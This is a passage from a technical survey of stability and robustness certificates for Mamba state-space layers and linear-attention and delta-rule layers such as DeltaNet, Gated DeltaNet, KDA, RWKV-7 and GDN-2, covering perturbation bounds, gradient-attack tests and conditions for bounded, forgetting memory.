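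The argument overlooks a cancellation. For one scalar state, the discretised input coefficient is

(1 − e^{−λΔ}) · 1/(λΔ) · ΔB = (1 − e^{−λΔ}) B/λ.

The input coefficient shrinks as the timescale Δ approaches zero, because its other factors together shrink faster than 1/(λΔ) grows. With λ = 1 and Δ equal to one millionth, the coefficient is about one millionth of B. A layer with a tiny timescale therefore barely responds to its input. The bound contains only one set of coefficients, so it does not account for the coefficients differing between the two runs.

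Qi and colleagues' measurements are harder to dismiss. They trained image classifiers that read pictures pixel by pixel, using TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 images, the difference between clean and attacked features grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's state-space component, far more than in models with fixed layers. Selective layers may well amplify changes more, even if small timescales are not the reason. But the rest of the network seems to have damped most of this growth. Under a ten-step gradient attack, the Mamba classifier kept 34.8 per cent accuracy, while two classifiers with fixed layers kept 36.0 and 37.4 per cent.

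### A bound that grows with the length

*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu, Chen and Qin, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) lets the timescale vary with the input. Its theorem bounds how far a changed input can move one layer without normalisation, for inputs from a known bounded set. The bound has two terms, one for the change in what drives the state and a *time-warp* term for the change in the timescale.

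The time-warp term rests on a simple estimate. The slope of e^{−λΔ} never exceeds λ in size, so if the timescales of the two runs differ by at most η_Δ, their transitions differ by at most λη_Δ. The stored state and the target are at most 2M apart, so each step adds at most 2Mλη_Δ to the gap. Without a floor on the timescale, nothing guarantees that later steps shrink what earlier ones have added. If the targets differ by at most η and the runs start from the same state, then after t steps

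|h_t − h̃_t| ≤ η + 2Mλη_Δ t.

Humphries and Midgley apply the result in this form to a single scalar state. With λ = M = 1, equal targets, and timescales that differ by at most 0.001, the bound rises by 0.002 per step. After 1,000 steps it reaches 2, which is vacuous because both states always lie between −1 and 1.

A floor Δ_lo stops the growth. Each step then shrinks the accumulated gap by at least e^{−λΔ_lo}, and the time-warp term levels off at

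2Mλη_Δ / (e^{λΔ_lo} − 1).

In the example, the cap is 0.199 when the floor Δ_lo is 0.01. The cap is roughly proportional to 1/Δ_lo, so it rises to 2 × 10¹⁸ with a floor of 10⁻²¹, like the one that interval arithmetic certified for the softplus version of the order-book model.

Cao and colleagues also give algorithms that extract the constants in their bounds from a trained model's weights, without using data. For a diagonal layer, these include the smallest and largest decay rates and a Lipschitz constant for the timescale. The Lipschitz constant follows from the norm of the matrix that computes the timescale's pre-activation, because softplus has a slope below 1. Using one set of constants for the whole state loosens the bound. In the bounded version of the order-book model, for example, it combines the slow decay of one coordinate with the sensitivity of another that decays 19 times as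 fast. Humphries and Midgley avoid this by treating each scalar state separately.

Two runs can separate almost as fast as this linear bound allows. Suppose both start at −1, with λ = 1 and a constant target of 1, and the timescale is 10⁻¹² in one run and 0.001 in the other, a difference of less than 0.001. The first run hardly moves while the second approaches 1, so the gap after t steps is about 2(1 − e^{−0.001t}). After 100 steps the gap is 0.19, and the bound is 0.2. Any proof that assumes only an additive limit on the timescale's change must allow for this gap.

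The example is unrealistic because no small change of input could produce it in a Mamba layer. A softplus timescale of 10⁻¹² requires a pre-activation of about −27.6. Raising that pre-activation by 0.001 raises the timescale by 0.1 per cent, to about 1.001 × 10⁻¹². The pre-activation would have to rise by more than 20 for the timescale to reach 0.001.

### Measuring the timescale on a log scale

Humphries and Midgley, whose paper appeared in November 2026, therefore limit the ratio of the two timescales. Let ρ now stand for the largest difference between their logarithms, so that

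|log Δ_t − log Δ̃_t| ≤ ρ at every step.

For softplus, the slope of log Δ with respect to the pre-activation is always below 1, so ρ is at most the change in the pre-activation. For the bounded timescale, whose range runs from 0.001 to 0.1, they use

Δ = 0.001 · 100^{sigmoid(z)},

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) lies between 0 and 1. The slope of log Δ is then at most a quarter of log 100, or about 1.15.

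The main step in the proof is a lemma about how much the transition can change. Write f(x) = 1 − e^{−x} for the input weight at x = λΔ. This function starts at 0 and bends downwards, so f(x)/x decreases as x grows. If the second run's value x̃ is larger than x by a factor r, then f(x̃) is at most r f(x), and so

f(x̃) − f(x) ≤ (r − 1) f(x).

If x̃ is smaller than x, the same property gives f(x̃) ≥ r f(x), with r now below 1, so the input weight falls by at most (1 − r) f(x). Since r lies between e^{−ρ} and e^ρ, both cases give

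|a_t − ã_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t).

The change in the transition is thus at most a fixed fraction of the input weight. An additive limit gives no such bound. At λΔ = 10⁻⁴, adding 0.01 to λΔ changes the transition by 99.5 times the input weight, whereas multiplying λΔ by e^{0.1} changes it by at most 0.105 times the input weight.

Now put the lemma into the three-term formula. The distance between h̃_{t−1} and c̃_t is at most 2M, provided that the second run's targets and starting state lie between −M and M. The targets of the two runs differ by at most η. Therefore

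|h_t − h̃_t| ≤ a_t |h_{t−1} − h̃_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t) [η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)].

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and a constant. If the gap starts at zero, it can never exceed the constant, so at every length

|h_t − h̃_t| ≤ η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

If the runs start from different states, the bound is a weighted average of the initial gap, with weight a_1 a_2 … a_t, and the constant, with weight 1 − a_1 a_2 … a_t. It therefore covers both the forgetting of the initial state and the bounded response to a changed input.

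No floor appears because a step that forgets less also adds less error. With a timescale of 10⁻²¹, the layer forgets almost nothing at each step, but it also adds almost nothing to the gap. The standard contraction estimate Lδ/(1 − α) misses this because it combines the largest error L from one possible step with the slowest contraction α from another. Humphries and Midgley point out that published incremental gains for gated recurrent networks contain a similar factor, the inverse of one minus an upper bound on the gate.

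The same bound follows from a continuous-time argument. When two runs have different timescales, the driving terms of their flows switch at different times, and Cao and colleagues state that this rules out a direct bound on the difference between the driving terms. Humphries and Midgley avoid this problem by rescaling the second run's clock at each step so that its switches line up with the first run's. This multiplies the second flow's velocity by Δ̃_t/Δ_t, which changes it by at most 2λM(e^ρ − 1). In a flow that decays at rate λ, a disturbance of that size causes a displacement of at most 2M(e^ρ − 1).

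If we know only an additive limit η_Δ on the change in Δ and a floor Δ_lo on Δ, we can set ρ = log(1 + η_Δ/Δ_lo). The time-warp term is then no larger than the corresponding term of Cao and colleagues, but it is hardly smaller when the floor is small. The advantage comes from bounding log Δ directly from the pre-activation, without first bounding Δ.

### How close the bound is to the worst case

To test how tight the bound is, Humphries and Midgley construct two runs and drive them as far apart as they can. The target alternates between M and −M in both runs. The first run has the longer timescale when the target is M, and the second when it is −M. The longer timescale is always e^ρ times the shorter.

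When all the timescales are tiny, a state barely moves at any one step and settles near the time-weighted average of its targets. The first run spends e^ρ units of time heading for M for every unit heading for −M, so it settles near

M (e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1) = M tanh(ρ/2).

The second run settles near −M tanh(ρ/2), and the gap between the two runs approaches 2M tanh(ρ/2). Adding η to all the first run's targets eventually raises its state by η. The gap then approaches η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), so no bound that depends only on M, η and ρ can be smaller than this.

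For ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and η = 0, the longer timescale is 1.65 times the shorter. The first run spends 62 per cent of its time moving towards 1 and settles near 0.245, the second settles near −0.245, and the gap between them approaches 0.490. The theorem's bound is 2(e^{0.5} − 1) = 1.297, or 2.65 times that gap. For small changes, the ratio of the bound to the gap tends to 2.

The largest possible gap is probably the lower value, η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), though Humphries and Midgley have not proved this. They searched for larger gaps by gradient ascent, starting from 64 random sequences and from others shaped like their construction, at lengths between 10 and 1,000 steps. They found none, and from 300 steps on, the largest gap they found was within 0.01 per cent of that value.

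When the targets are equal, the gap is at most 2M whatever the timescales are. The theorem's bound, 2M(e^ρ − 1), is larger than this once ρ exceeds log 2, which allows one timescale to be more than twice the other. Splitting a large change into small steps gives a better bound. In the example with ρ = 0.5, we can insert nine intermediate runs with the same targets, so that the timescales of neighbouring runs differ by a factor of at most e^{0.05}. The theorem bounds each of the ten gaps by 0.1025, and their sum by 1.025. As the number of intermediate runs grows, the total tends to 2Mρ, which is 1 here. Changing the targets afterwards, with the timescales fixed, adds at most η. The gap is therefore at most η + 2Mρ for changes of any size, and this bound grows in proportion to them, as an incremental gain should.

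### A certificate for a trained block

The theorem covers one scalar state, but a Mamba block contains thousands of them, along with a convolution, several projections and a gate. Humphries and Midgley extend the bound to the output of a whole block and compute it for their order-book model. The data cover trading on 28 January 2021 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and consist of about 4.55 million rows with 43 features each. The model uses 100 consecutive rows to predict how the price will change over the next 100.

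On part of the held-out data, the bounded version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual price changes (95 per cent interval 0.075 to 0.197). So the model had learned something, though it is far smaller than typical language models. Each version was trained only once, and the two final models come from different points in training, so the experiment does not show which timescale rule makes a model more robust.

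The certificate allows every coordinate of the block's normalised input to change by up to δ at every position. It then follows the change through the block:

1. The input projection, the convolution and the activation limit the change in u_t. The next projections turn this into limits for B_t, C_t and the timescale's pre-activation.
2. The change in the pre-activation gives ρ. The change in the target is at most (B̂ · change in u + û · change in B)/λ, where B̂ and û are the largest sizes that interval arithmetic allows.
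3. The theorem bounds the change in each state.
4. A similar product rule covers the readout, where C_t multiplies the state, and the gate, where another function of the input multiplies the result. The output projection then adds up all the channels.

Dividing the final bound by δ gives a certified slope for small changes. To compare methods, Humphries and Midgley repeated the calculation with an additive time-warp term like that of Cao and colleagues.

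| Timescale rule and block | Certified slope, log scale | Additive bound after 5,000 steps, no floor | Additive bound at any length, certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, first block | 9.34 × 10⁶ | 539 times as large | 23.1 times as large |
| Bounded, second block | 6.08 × 10⁶ | 538 times as large | 22.4 times as large |
| Softplus, first block | 1.85 × 10⁷ | 1.95 × 10⁴ times as large | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ times as large |
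| Softplus, second block | 1.46 × 10⁷ | 1.97 × 10⁴ times as large | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ times as large |

With bounded timescales, the additive bound is tighter for about the first 8 steps. After that, it grows by about 0.11 times the log-scale bound per step until the floor stops it. With softplus, the additive bound is looser at every length, and its floor is too small to have a visible effect within 5,000 steps.

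The factor of about 23 in the bounded version comes mostly from the range of timescales the design permits. When the largest permitted timescale is 100 times the smallest, the ratio of the two time-warp terms in one state can't exceed 25.8, whatever the trained weights are. A narrower range would shrink the advantage. Humphries and Midgley also tested the additive bound with a more generous floor, the smallest timescale that an attack on the block's input could reach. Over the whole block, the additive bound was still 8.5 to 12 times as large as theirs. In about a tenth of the individual states, however, an exact floor could make the additive term the smaller of the two.

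The log scale makes the bound independent of length without a floor, but the bound is still large. With a slope of 9.34 × 10⁶, it guarantees that the output moves by less than 0.01 only if the input changes by less than about 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1 are already 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the certificate is vacuous as a guarantee against noisy market data.

In the bounded version, most of the certified slope comes from the timescale. At the output coordinate where the slope is largest, the time-warp term, which a fixed-weight layer would not have, contributes 87 to 89 per cent. The terms that the two methods share contribute the remaining 11 to 13 per cent.

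### What attacks find

Attacks give a lower bound on the true sensitivity. Humphries and Midgley used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging input changes on four held-out stretches of data, at lengths of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps. For changes of size 10⁻⁶, the certified slope was between 3.06 × 10⁵ and 3.23 × 10⁶ times the largest slope the attacks found. The largest slopes found therefore lie between about 2 and 60.

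The attacks support the claim that sensitivity does not grow in proportion to length. From 10 to 5,000 steps, the largest slope found rose by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the additive bound without a floor rose by a factor of at least 445. Part of the slope's rise comes from longer sequences having more output positions. At the last position alone, the slope rose by a factor of 1.06 to 2.3.

An attack gives only a lower limit on sensitivity, so the gap of up to three million could mean that the attacks are weak. A second certificate, computed around each recorded input, makes this unlikely. It uses the timescales that occurred and replaces the distance 2M with the actual distance between state and target. For changes up to 10⁻⁴, this certificate is at most 12.7 times the slope found by attack, so the attacks underestimate sensitivity around those inputs by at most that factor.

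The certificate for all inputs also covers sequences that are far from the recorded ones and that no market produces, and the block may be far more sensitive on some of them. The attacks on four stretches of data and the local certificates cannot show how much of the gap comes from such inputs and how much from loose bounds in the certificate's arithmetic.

Omitting the log-scale limit changed the local certificate's result by at most 0.034 per cent. Once the timescale Δ_t is known, dividing the additive limit by Δ_t gives the log-scale limit to first order, so the two are nearly equivalent. The choice between them matters only when a proof has to cover every timescale the layer might produce.

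### Where the slack arises

Humphries and Midgley traced the loss through the block by comparing the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random input perturbations caused there. The table below gives the figures for the first block of the bounded version. Its last column divides each ratio by the one before it.

| Stage | Certified change ÷ largest observed change | Increase at this stage |
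|---|---|---|
| Scan input u_t | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Input matrix B_t | 134 | 16 |
| Target B_t u_t/λ | 537 | 4 |
| State h_t | 1.54 × 10⁴ | 29 |
| Readout | 3.24 × 10⁵ | 21 |
| Gate and output projection | 4.65 × 10⁷ | 144 |

These ratios overstate the slack because random perturbations rarely hit the worst direction. The last ratio is at least 14 times the one from the gradient attacks, so the ratios are better for comparing stages than for measuring the total slack. The last three stages ranked in the same order in all four blocks, with a factor of 98 to 147 for the gate and output projection, 18 to 39 for the scan, and 14 to 29 for the readout.

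The bound loosens most at the final output projection, because it sums 128 channels. To cover the worst case, the bound must allow every channel to change by its maximum, with the worst possible sign and its gate as open as it can be. The signs alone can explain a good part of the excess. If 128 changes of equal size had random signs, their sum would typically be about 11 times a single change, but the bound uses 128 times. The readout has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it sums 16 states per channel.

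The proof assumes that the state and target are 2M apart at every step of the scan, which would require them to be at opposite ends of the interval each time. M is also pessimistic, since it combines the largest B_t with the largest u_t even if no single input produces both. The factor lost at each stage would be tolerable alone, but the factors multiply.

All these losses arise because interval arithmetic treats dependent quantities as independent. One vector determines u_t, B_t, C_t and the timescale, so they cannot all reach their extremes at once. The joint bound on the normalisation and the next linear map avoids this loss at the start of the block, but it is harder to extend to the later stages because those stages multiply activations together.

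### When the code departs from the proof

The trained models in this experiment use the exact zero-order hold, whereas Mamba's released code uses the input term Δ_t B_t u_t. The difference is easy to miss. Cevaal and colleagues describe the network with the code's rule, but for the boundedness of its states they cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that treats the scan as an exact sampling of a continuous flow.

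Under the code's rule, the target also contains the factor Ψ(λΔ_t), where Ψ(x) = x/(1 − e^{−x}). A change of timescale therefore acts twice, through the speed of the move and through its destination. Let G = Ψ(λΔ_hi), where Δ_hi is the ceiling on the timescale, and let η now bound the change in B_t u_t/λ and M its size. For two runs that start from zero, Humphries and Midgley prove

|h_t − h̃_t| ≤ Gη + 3GM(e^ρ − 1).

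For λ = M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, the exact rule gives a bound of 0.020, and the code's rule with a ceiling of 3 gives 0.095. The bound still needs no floor and holds at every length, so changing the rule loosens it by a constant factor as long as the ceiling is moderate. The theorem does not cover Mamba-3's complex transitions.

Rounding limits how small a change the certificate can describe. In float32, one run of the bounded version can accumulate a rounding error of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ M. For input changes of 10⁻⁶, the combined rounding errors of two runs exceed the certified change of the state in 49 per cent of the first block's states and 61 per cent of the second's. A certificate for the program that actually runs must therefore include a rounding term.

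Humphries and Midgley calculate the certificate's intervals in float32 without rounding the end points outwards, so the results are not strict upper bounds in the last digits. This hardly matters when the slack is a factor of a million, but it would matter for a tight bound or a formal audit. Their checks in a proof assistant do not cover the ratio lemma or the gap theorem.

The most serious mismatch occurs when a transition rounds to exactly 1, as the slowest transitions of the bounded version do in bfloat16. The update is then no longer the weighted average that the proof requires. Suppose the true transition is 0.9991, and the program computes the input weight, 0.0009, separately and keeps the state in higher precision. The rounded transition and the input weight now add up to 1.0009, and the layer becomes a running sum. Under a constant target of 1, a state that starts at 0 passes 1 after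 about 1,100 steps and keeps rising. If the targets of two runs differ by η, the gap between their states grows by 0.0009η per step without limit, although the theorem bounds it by η.

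## Certifying linear attention and delta-rule layers

Linear attention stores its memory in a matrix S. Give S one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key, so that a query q reads out y = Sq. Most linear-attention layers in current use build on one of three updates:

- plain linear attention: S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
- gated linear attention: S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, with α_t below 1
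- the delta rule: S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The delta rule corrects what the memory holds under the current key k. If k has length 1, the update changes what the memory returns for k from Sk to (1 − β)Sk + βv, so β = 1 replaces the old value with v and β = 0 changes nothing.

All the coefficients depend on the input, not on S, so the gap between two runs on the same inputs depends only on the factors that multiply S, as in a selective layer.

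### Conditions for forgetting

Plain linear attention is a running sum, so it is non-expansive but not contracting. A gate multiplies the gap between two states by exactly α_t at each step, so the layer contracts if α_t stays below some fixed number smaller than 1 for every admissible input. In Mamba-2, where α_t = e^{−λΔ_t}, this again requires a positive lower bound on the timescale Δ_t.

The delta rule leaves the part of each row orthogonal to k alone and multiplies the part along k by 1 − β‖k‖². It is non-expansive exactly when that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means

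0 ≤ β‖k‖² ≤ 2.

If β = 1.5 and ‖k‖² = 1, the factor is −0.5, so the gap along k halves and changes sign. If ‖k‖² is 2 instead, the factor is −2, and repeating the token ten times multiplies the gap by 1,024.

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) derives the delta rule as one Euler step, of length β, along a flow that reduces the error between Sk and v. The exact flow never increases this error, but if β is too large, the Euler step overshoots and increases it.

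Key normalisation prevents this, because the condition depends only on β when ‖k‖ = 1. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made DeltaNet, the basic delta-rule layer, practical to train at scale. Its version of the layer computes β with a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and divides each key by its Euclidean length. An earlier version divided by the sum of absolute entries, which also keeps the Euclidean length at or below 1. Changing the normalisation lowered perplexity on Wikitext from 31.1 to 28.0 in a model with 340 million parameters.

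Their stability argument gives the eigenvalue along k as 1 − β‖k‖, but it should be 1 − β‖k‖². The conclusion still holds for keys of length at most 1, but with longer keys the formula can make an unstable update look stable. With β = 1 and ‖k‖ = 1.6, it gives −0.6, while the true eigenvalue is −1.56. *PRISM* (2026) gives the correct version for β between 0 and 1 and keys of length at most 1.

An eigenvalue test is enough here only because I − βkkᵀ is symmetric, so its largest eigenvalue magnitude equals the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If every transition matrix passes the test, no product of them can stretch a vector either, whatever the order of the tokens. The identity matrix is therefore a common Lyapunov matrix for all the transitions.

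The delta rule alone still does not guarantee a rate of forgetting. Each update changes the memory along only one direction, so repeating a single token never erases the rest. With β = 1, d mutually orthogonal keys completely clear a memory of key dimension d, but an input set that allows repetition also includes texts that never clear it. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* concludes that normalised keys and a sigmoid make the memory decay appropriately, but this holds only for directions in which keys keep occurring.

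*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combines the two mechanisms in Gated DeltaNet, whose transition matrix is α(I − βkkᵀ). *MIRA* (2026) shows that, for unit keys, the eigenvalues are α in every direction orthogonal to k and α(1 − β) along k. Because the matrix is symmetric, the layer contracts whenever α is bounded above by a constant less than 1 and β‖k‖² is at most 2.

### Non-expansive does not mean bounded

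Let the memory have a single row s, and let β = 1, every key have length 1 and every value equal 1. Choose each key orthogonal to the current row. The erasure then finds nothing to remove, and the update adds k to s at a right angle. By Pythagoras,

‖s_t‖² = ‖s_{t−1}‖² + 1,

so from an empty memory the norm after t steps is √t. Two key dimensions are enough. The row starts at (1, 0), moves to (1, 1) after the key (0, 1), and moves to about (1.71, 0.29) after the key (0.71, −0.71). After 10,000 steps its norm is 100, although no step ever widened the gap between two runs.

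Growth can't be faster than this at β = 1. For unit keys and any β from 0 up to but not including 2, maximising over the old content along k gives

‖S_t‖² ≤ ‖S_{t−1}‖² + β‖v_t‖²/(2 − β),

where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries. At β = 1.5 the worst growth is √3 times as large as at β = 1. At β = 2 the bound breaks down, and rightly so. Repeating one key with values that alternate between 1 and −1 then takes the stored number through 2, −4, 6, −8 and so on.

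A gate of 0.9 stops the growth. The recurrence becomes ‖s_t‖² = 0.81‖s_{t−1}‖² + 1, which levels off at 1/0.19, so the norm never exceeds 2.29. The same bound holds for every β between 0 and 1. Adding up norms, as for a generic contracting system, gives a looser bound of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which gated linear attention without erasure reaches if the same key and value repeat. For a gate of 0.999, the two bounds are 22.4 and 1,000.

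Random data usually behave better than the worst case. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) bounds the long-run average of ‖S‖² for DeltaNet by 2E‖v‖²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ. For unit keys spread evenly over 64 dimensions and values of length 1, the bound is 128, which corresponds to a typical norm of about 11 at any length. The bound applies to a distribution of tokens, so it doesn't contradict the √t example, where each key depends on everything stored so far. If the keys rarely point in some direction, λ_min can be close to zero and the bound arbitrarily large.

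### Changed keys, values and gates

Suppose the memory has one row, (100, 0), and the next token has key (1, 0), value 0 and β = 1. The update erases the whole row. If the key is rotated by 0.01 radians, the update leaves a remainder of length 1.0. The change in the new state is therefore 100 times the change in the key, and this factor is the length of the stored row.

This is the delta-rule form of the mismatch between transitions that complicated selective layers. Let G_t be the size of the gap, M a bound on the state and V a bound on the values. Write δ_k, δ_v, δ_α and δ_β for the largest changes in the keys, values, gates and writing strengths. For Gated DeltaNet with unit keys, β at most 1 and gates at most ᾱ,

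G_t ≤ ᾱ G_{t−1} + M δ_α + (M + V)(δ_k + δ_β) + δ_v.

The value change is the only one that is not multiplied by the state or the values. If only the values change, the gap follows the same recurrence as a state that stores v − ṽ, so the sharper bound of 2.29 times δ_v applies at ᾱ = 0.9. For keys, the inequality gives (2.29 + 1)/0.1, or about 33 times δ_k. At ᾱ = 0.999, the factors are 22.4 for values and about 23,000 for keys.

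DeltaNet without a gate has no finite incremental gain. If we run the √t example twice and raise every value by δ in one of the runs, the gap between the runs grows as δ√t.

Normalised keys are sensitive to small changes in the raw key when the raw key is short. If the raw key has length 0.001, a perpendicular change of the same length turns the normalised key by 45 degrees. Key normalisation ensures non-expansive updates, but this sensitivity makes it harder to certify a gain with respect to the layer's raw input. As with layer normalisation, one can exclude short raw keys from the input set or measure changes after the normalisation.

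A gate g near 1 causes less trouble if the write shrinks as g approaches 1. Gated RFA, one of the recurrences that Yang, Wang and colleagues list, multiplies S by g and then adds (1 − g)vkᵀ. Each entry of S is then a weighted average of its old value and the matching entry of vkᵀ, as in a selective layer with the exact zero-order hold. The bound on the state and the log-timescale bound of Humphries and Midgley therefore also apply here, with −log g in place of λΔ.

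### The denominator in normalised linear attention

The original linear attention divides Sφ(q) by n·φ(q), where S is the state and n is the sum of the transformed keys φ(k_j). If the entries of φ are positive, the output is an average of the values and stays bounded even as S grows. The starting state's effect on the output also fades, but only as 1/t if every token adds about the same amount to the denominator.

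Division can also make the output extremely sensitive to small changes in the keys. Suppose that φ is the identity, the query is 1, the keys are 1 and −0.99, and the values are 1 and −1. The numerator is 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so the output is 199. Changing the second key to −0.98 gives 1.98/0.02 = 99. The output changes by 100 when the key changes by 0.01, a ratio of 10,000, and this ratio grows without bound as the denominator approaches 0.

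Positive features keep the denominator from changing sign, but it can still be small, which can make the output very sensitive to the features. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and −1, and each has a single feature, as a rectifier (which sets negative inputs to 0) might produce. If both features equal 0.001, the output is 0. If the first rises to 0.002, the output rises to 1/3, about 333 times the change in the feature.

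The function that Katharopoulos and colleagues used avoids this. It equals e^x for negative x and 1 + x otherwise, so its slope never exceeds its value. If every entry of every projected key changes by at most δ, each unnormalised score changes by a factor between e^{−δ} and e^{δ}. The averaging weights then change by a factor of at most e^{2δ} in either direction, and the output changes by at most V(e^{2δ} − 1). This holds at any sequence length and needs no lower bound on the denominator, but it assumes exact arithmetic and fixed values.

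According to Yang, Wang and colleagues, the denominator can cause numerical instability, and recent layers drop it. The mLSTM layer keeps it but sets its minimum to 1, which would have limited the outputs in the first example to 1.99 and 1.98. Dropping the denominator removes sensitivity to small sums but also the averaging that kept the output bounded, so a gate or the delta rule has to control the state instead.

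### Gates that differ between channels

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) presented Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each key channel its own decay. Its transition is D(I − βkkᵀ), where the diagonal matrix D holds the decays. When all channels have the same decay, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes KDA as a component of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time of writing.

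This transition matrix need not be symmetric, but *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that its eigenvalues are real and lie between 0 and 1 if β and all the decays are between 0 and 1. The proof rescales the channels by the square roots of the decays, which makes the matrix symmetric. Because the decays change with every token, the rescaling does too, so the eigenvalue result covers only a single frozen step.

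Multiplying a vector by D scales its norm by at most D's largest entry, and multiplying by I − βkkᵀ never increases the norm when β‖k‖² is at most 2. KDA is therefore non-expansive for every sequence, and it contracts if all channel decays stay below a common bound smaller than 1.

The guaranteed rate of forgetting may still be too slow to be useful. Wang (2026), in *Recurrent Amplification and Exact Nonexpansiveness Criteria for Query-Driven Erasure*, replayed one Gated DeltaNet head of the pretrained language model Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base on 4,096 tokens of repeated text. In the direction that faded least, 99.94 per cent of an initial gap between two states remained at the end. The median gate was about 8 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, which float32 rounds to exactly 1. Wang picked this head because a modified update amplified its state, so other heads may forget faster.

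### Reading along one direction and erasing along another

RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN-2) give each key channel its own erasing strength. The layer then reads old content along one direction and subtracts it along another, which breaks the symmetry that the delta rule's stability depends on.

In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the transition diag(w) − κ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The removal key κ has length 1, the decays w lie between 0.545 and 1, and the erasing strengths a lie between 0 and 1. They prove that all eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1 and that at most one is negative. They also bound every product of transitions by 1/√a_min, where a_min is the smallest entry of a, but only if a is the same at every token. Even then, the gap between two states can grow at first, by up to a factor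 of 10 if a_min is 0.01.

In the released models a varies with the input, and Peng and colleagues say openly that their proof doesn't cover this. They report no problems in practice. The restriction isn't a technicality, however. Consider

A = [[0.82, −0.2], [−0.36, 0.6]],

which results from a key of (0.447, 0.894), erasing strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, and no decay. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.42. Its transpose is also a possible transition, with another unit key and strengths of about 0.40 and 0.72. Alternating the two multiplies one direction of the state by 1.031 every two tokens, or by more than 10¹³ in 2,000 tokens. With decays of 0.995, which RWKV-7 permits, the growth is still about 2 per cent per pair. A trained model may never produce such a sequence, but no proof that relies only on the permitted ranges can exclude it.

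GDN-2 shows the same mechanism in training. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, write its erasure as I − k(b ⊙ k)ᵀ, with erasing strengths b between 0 and 1, and calculate exactly how much it can stretch a state:

½[√(μ² + γ²) + √((2 − μ)² + γ²)].

Here μ is the component of b ⊙ k along k, and γ is the length of the component orthogonal to k. The result exceeds 1 whenever γ is positive, and its maximum over all keys and strengths is 2/√3, about 1.155. Channel decays of at most 0.866 would therefore make GDN-2 non-expansive, but the layer would then lose 99 per cent of its content within 33 tokens.

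Training GDN-2 models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, both in purely recurrent models and in hybrids with attention, failed in 3 of 8 pretraining runs and in 4 of 8 runs that began directly with post-training. All five post-training runs that followed a successful pretraining finished. In a replay of one failure, the state overflowed at token 52,736. When all writes after the first 64 tokens were set to zero, the GDN-2 state kept growing, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed. Since nothing new entered the memory, this points to the transitions as the cause.

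Monitoring the loss would not have caught the problem early. One run finished normally although an entry of its state had reached 3 × 10³⁶, about a hundredth of the largest number float32 can represent.

Their repair splits the erasing strength equally between the two copies of the key, so the layer reads and erases along the same direction. With √b on each copy, the squared length of the effective key is at most 1, so the delta-rule condition holds. An extra write, limited by the decay, makes up for some of the lost flexibility. They prove that the state grows at most in proportion to √T over T tokens, the same rate as in the orthogonal-key example. The constraint improved performance on RULER, a test of long-context retrieval, where the purely recurrent model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 6.8 points higher than GDN-2 at 128,000 tokens.

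Wang analyses another asymmetric design, the Query-derived Erase Direction (QED), which modifies the erasing vector by adding a part of the query orthogonal to the key. For a scalar gate, this addition does not change the transition's eigenvalues. In a synthetic example with 32 dimensions and a gate of 0.995, one cycle of 32 tokens multiplies the dominant direction by 1.26. If the sign of every added query component is reversed, the cycle instead shrinks every state in the long run, with a factor of 0.22, although each step's eigenvalues and maximum stretch stay the same. A test that uses only these one-step values therefore cannot distinguish the two sequences.

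For certification, Wang derives an exact test of whether a single step can stretch the state. With gate α, erasing strength β, correction strength λ and orthogonal query part q⊥, the step is non-expansive exactly when

α²(1 − β)² + α²β²λ²‖q⊥‖²/(1 − α²) ≤ 1.

In the example (β = 0.8, ‖q⊥‖² = 0.96), λ can be at most about 0.125, but Wang used 0.24. The second term grows rapidly as α approaches 1, so the test permits little asymmetry when memory is long. A version of the test that allows a separate decay for each channel takes time proportional to the key dimension. If every admissible input passes, the layer is non-expansive for sequences of any length.

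Failing the test does not prove that a layer is unstable. In 36 replays of pretrained features with fixed gates, every step failed, but the state still shrank over every stretch of text that Wang sampled. With the pretrained gates, adding the correction to the Qwen head raised the largest gain over 4,096 tokens from 0.9994 to 1.398. That model was not trained with QED, so the replay shows what the update can do with realistic keys and queries, but a model trained with QED might behave differently.

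| Layer | What multiplies S | Non-expansive for every input? | Guaranteed rate of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | yes | none |
| Gated linear attention | αI | yes | the ceiling on α |
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ | if β‖k‖² ≤ 2 | none |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | if β‖k‖² ≤ 2 | the ceiling on α |
| KDA | D(I − βkkᵀ) | if β‖k‖² ≤ 2 | the ceiling on all channel decays |
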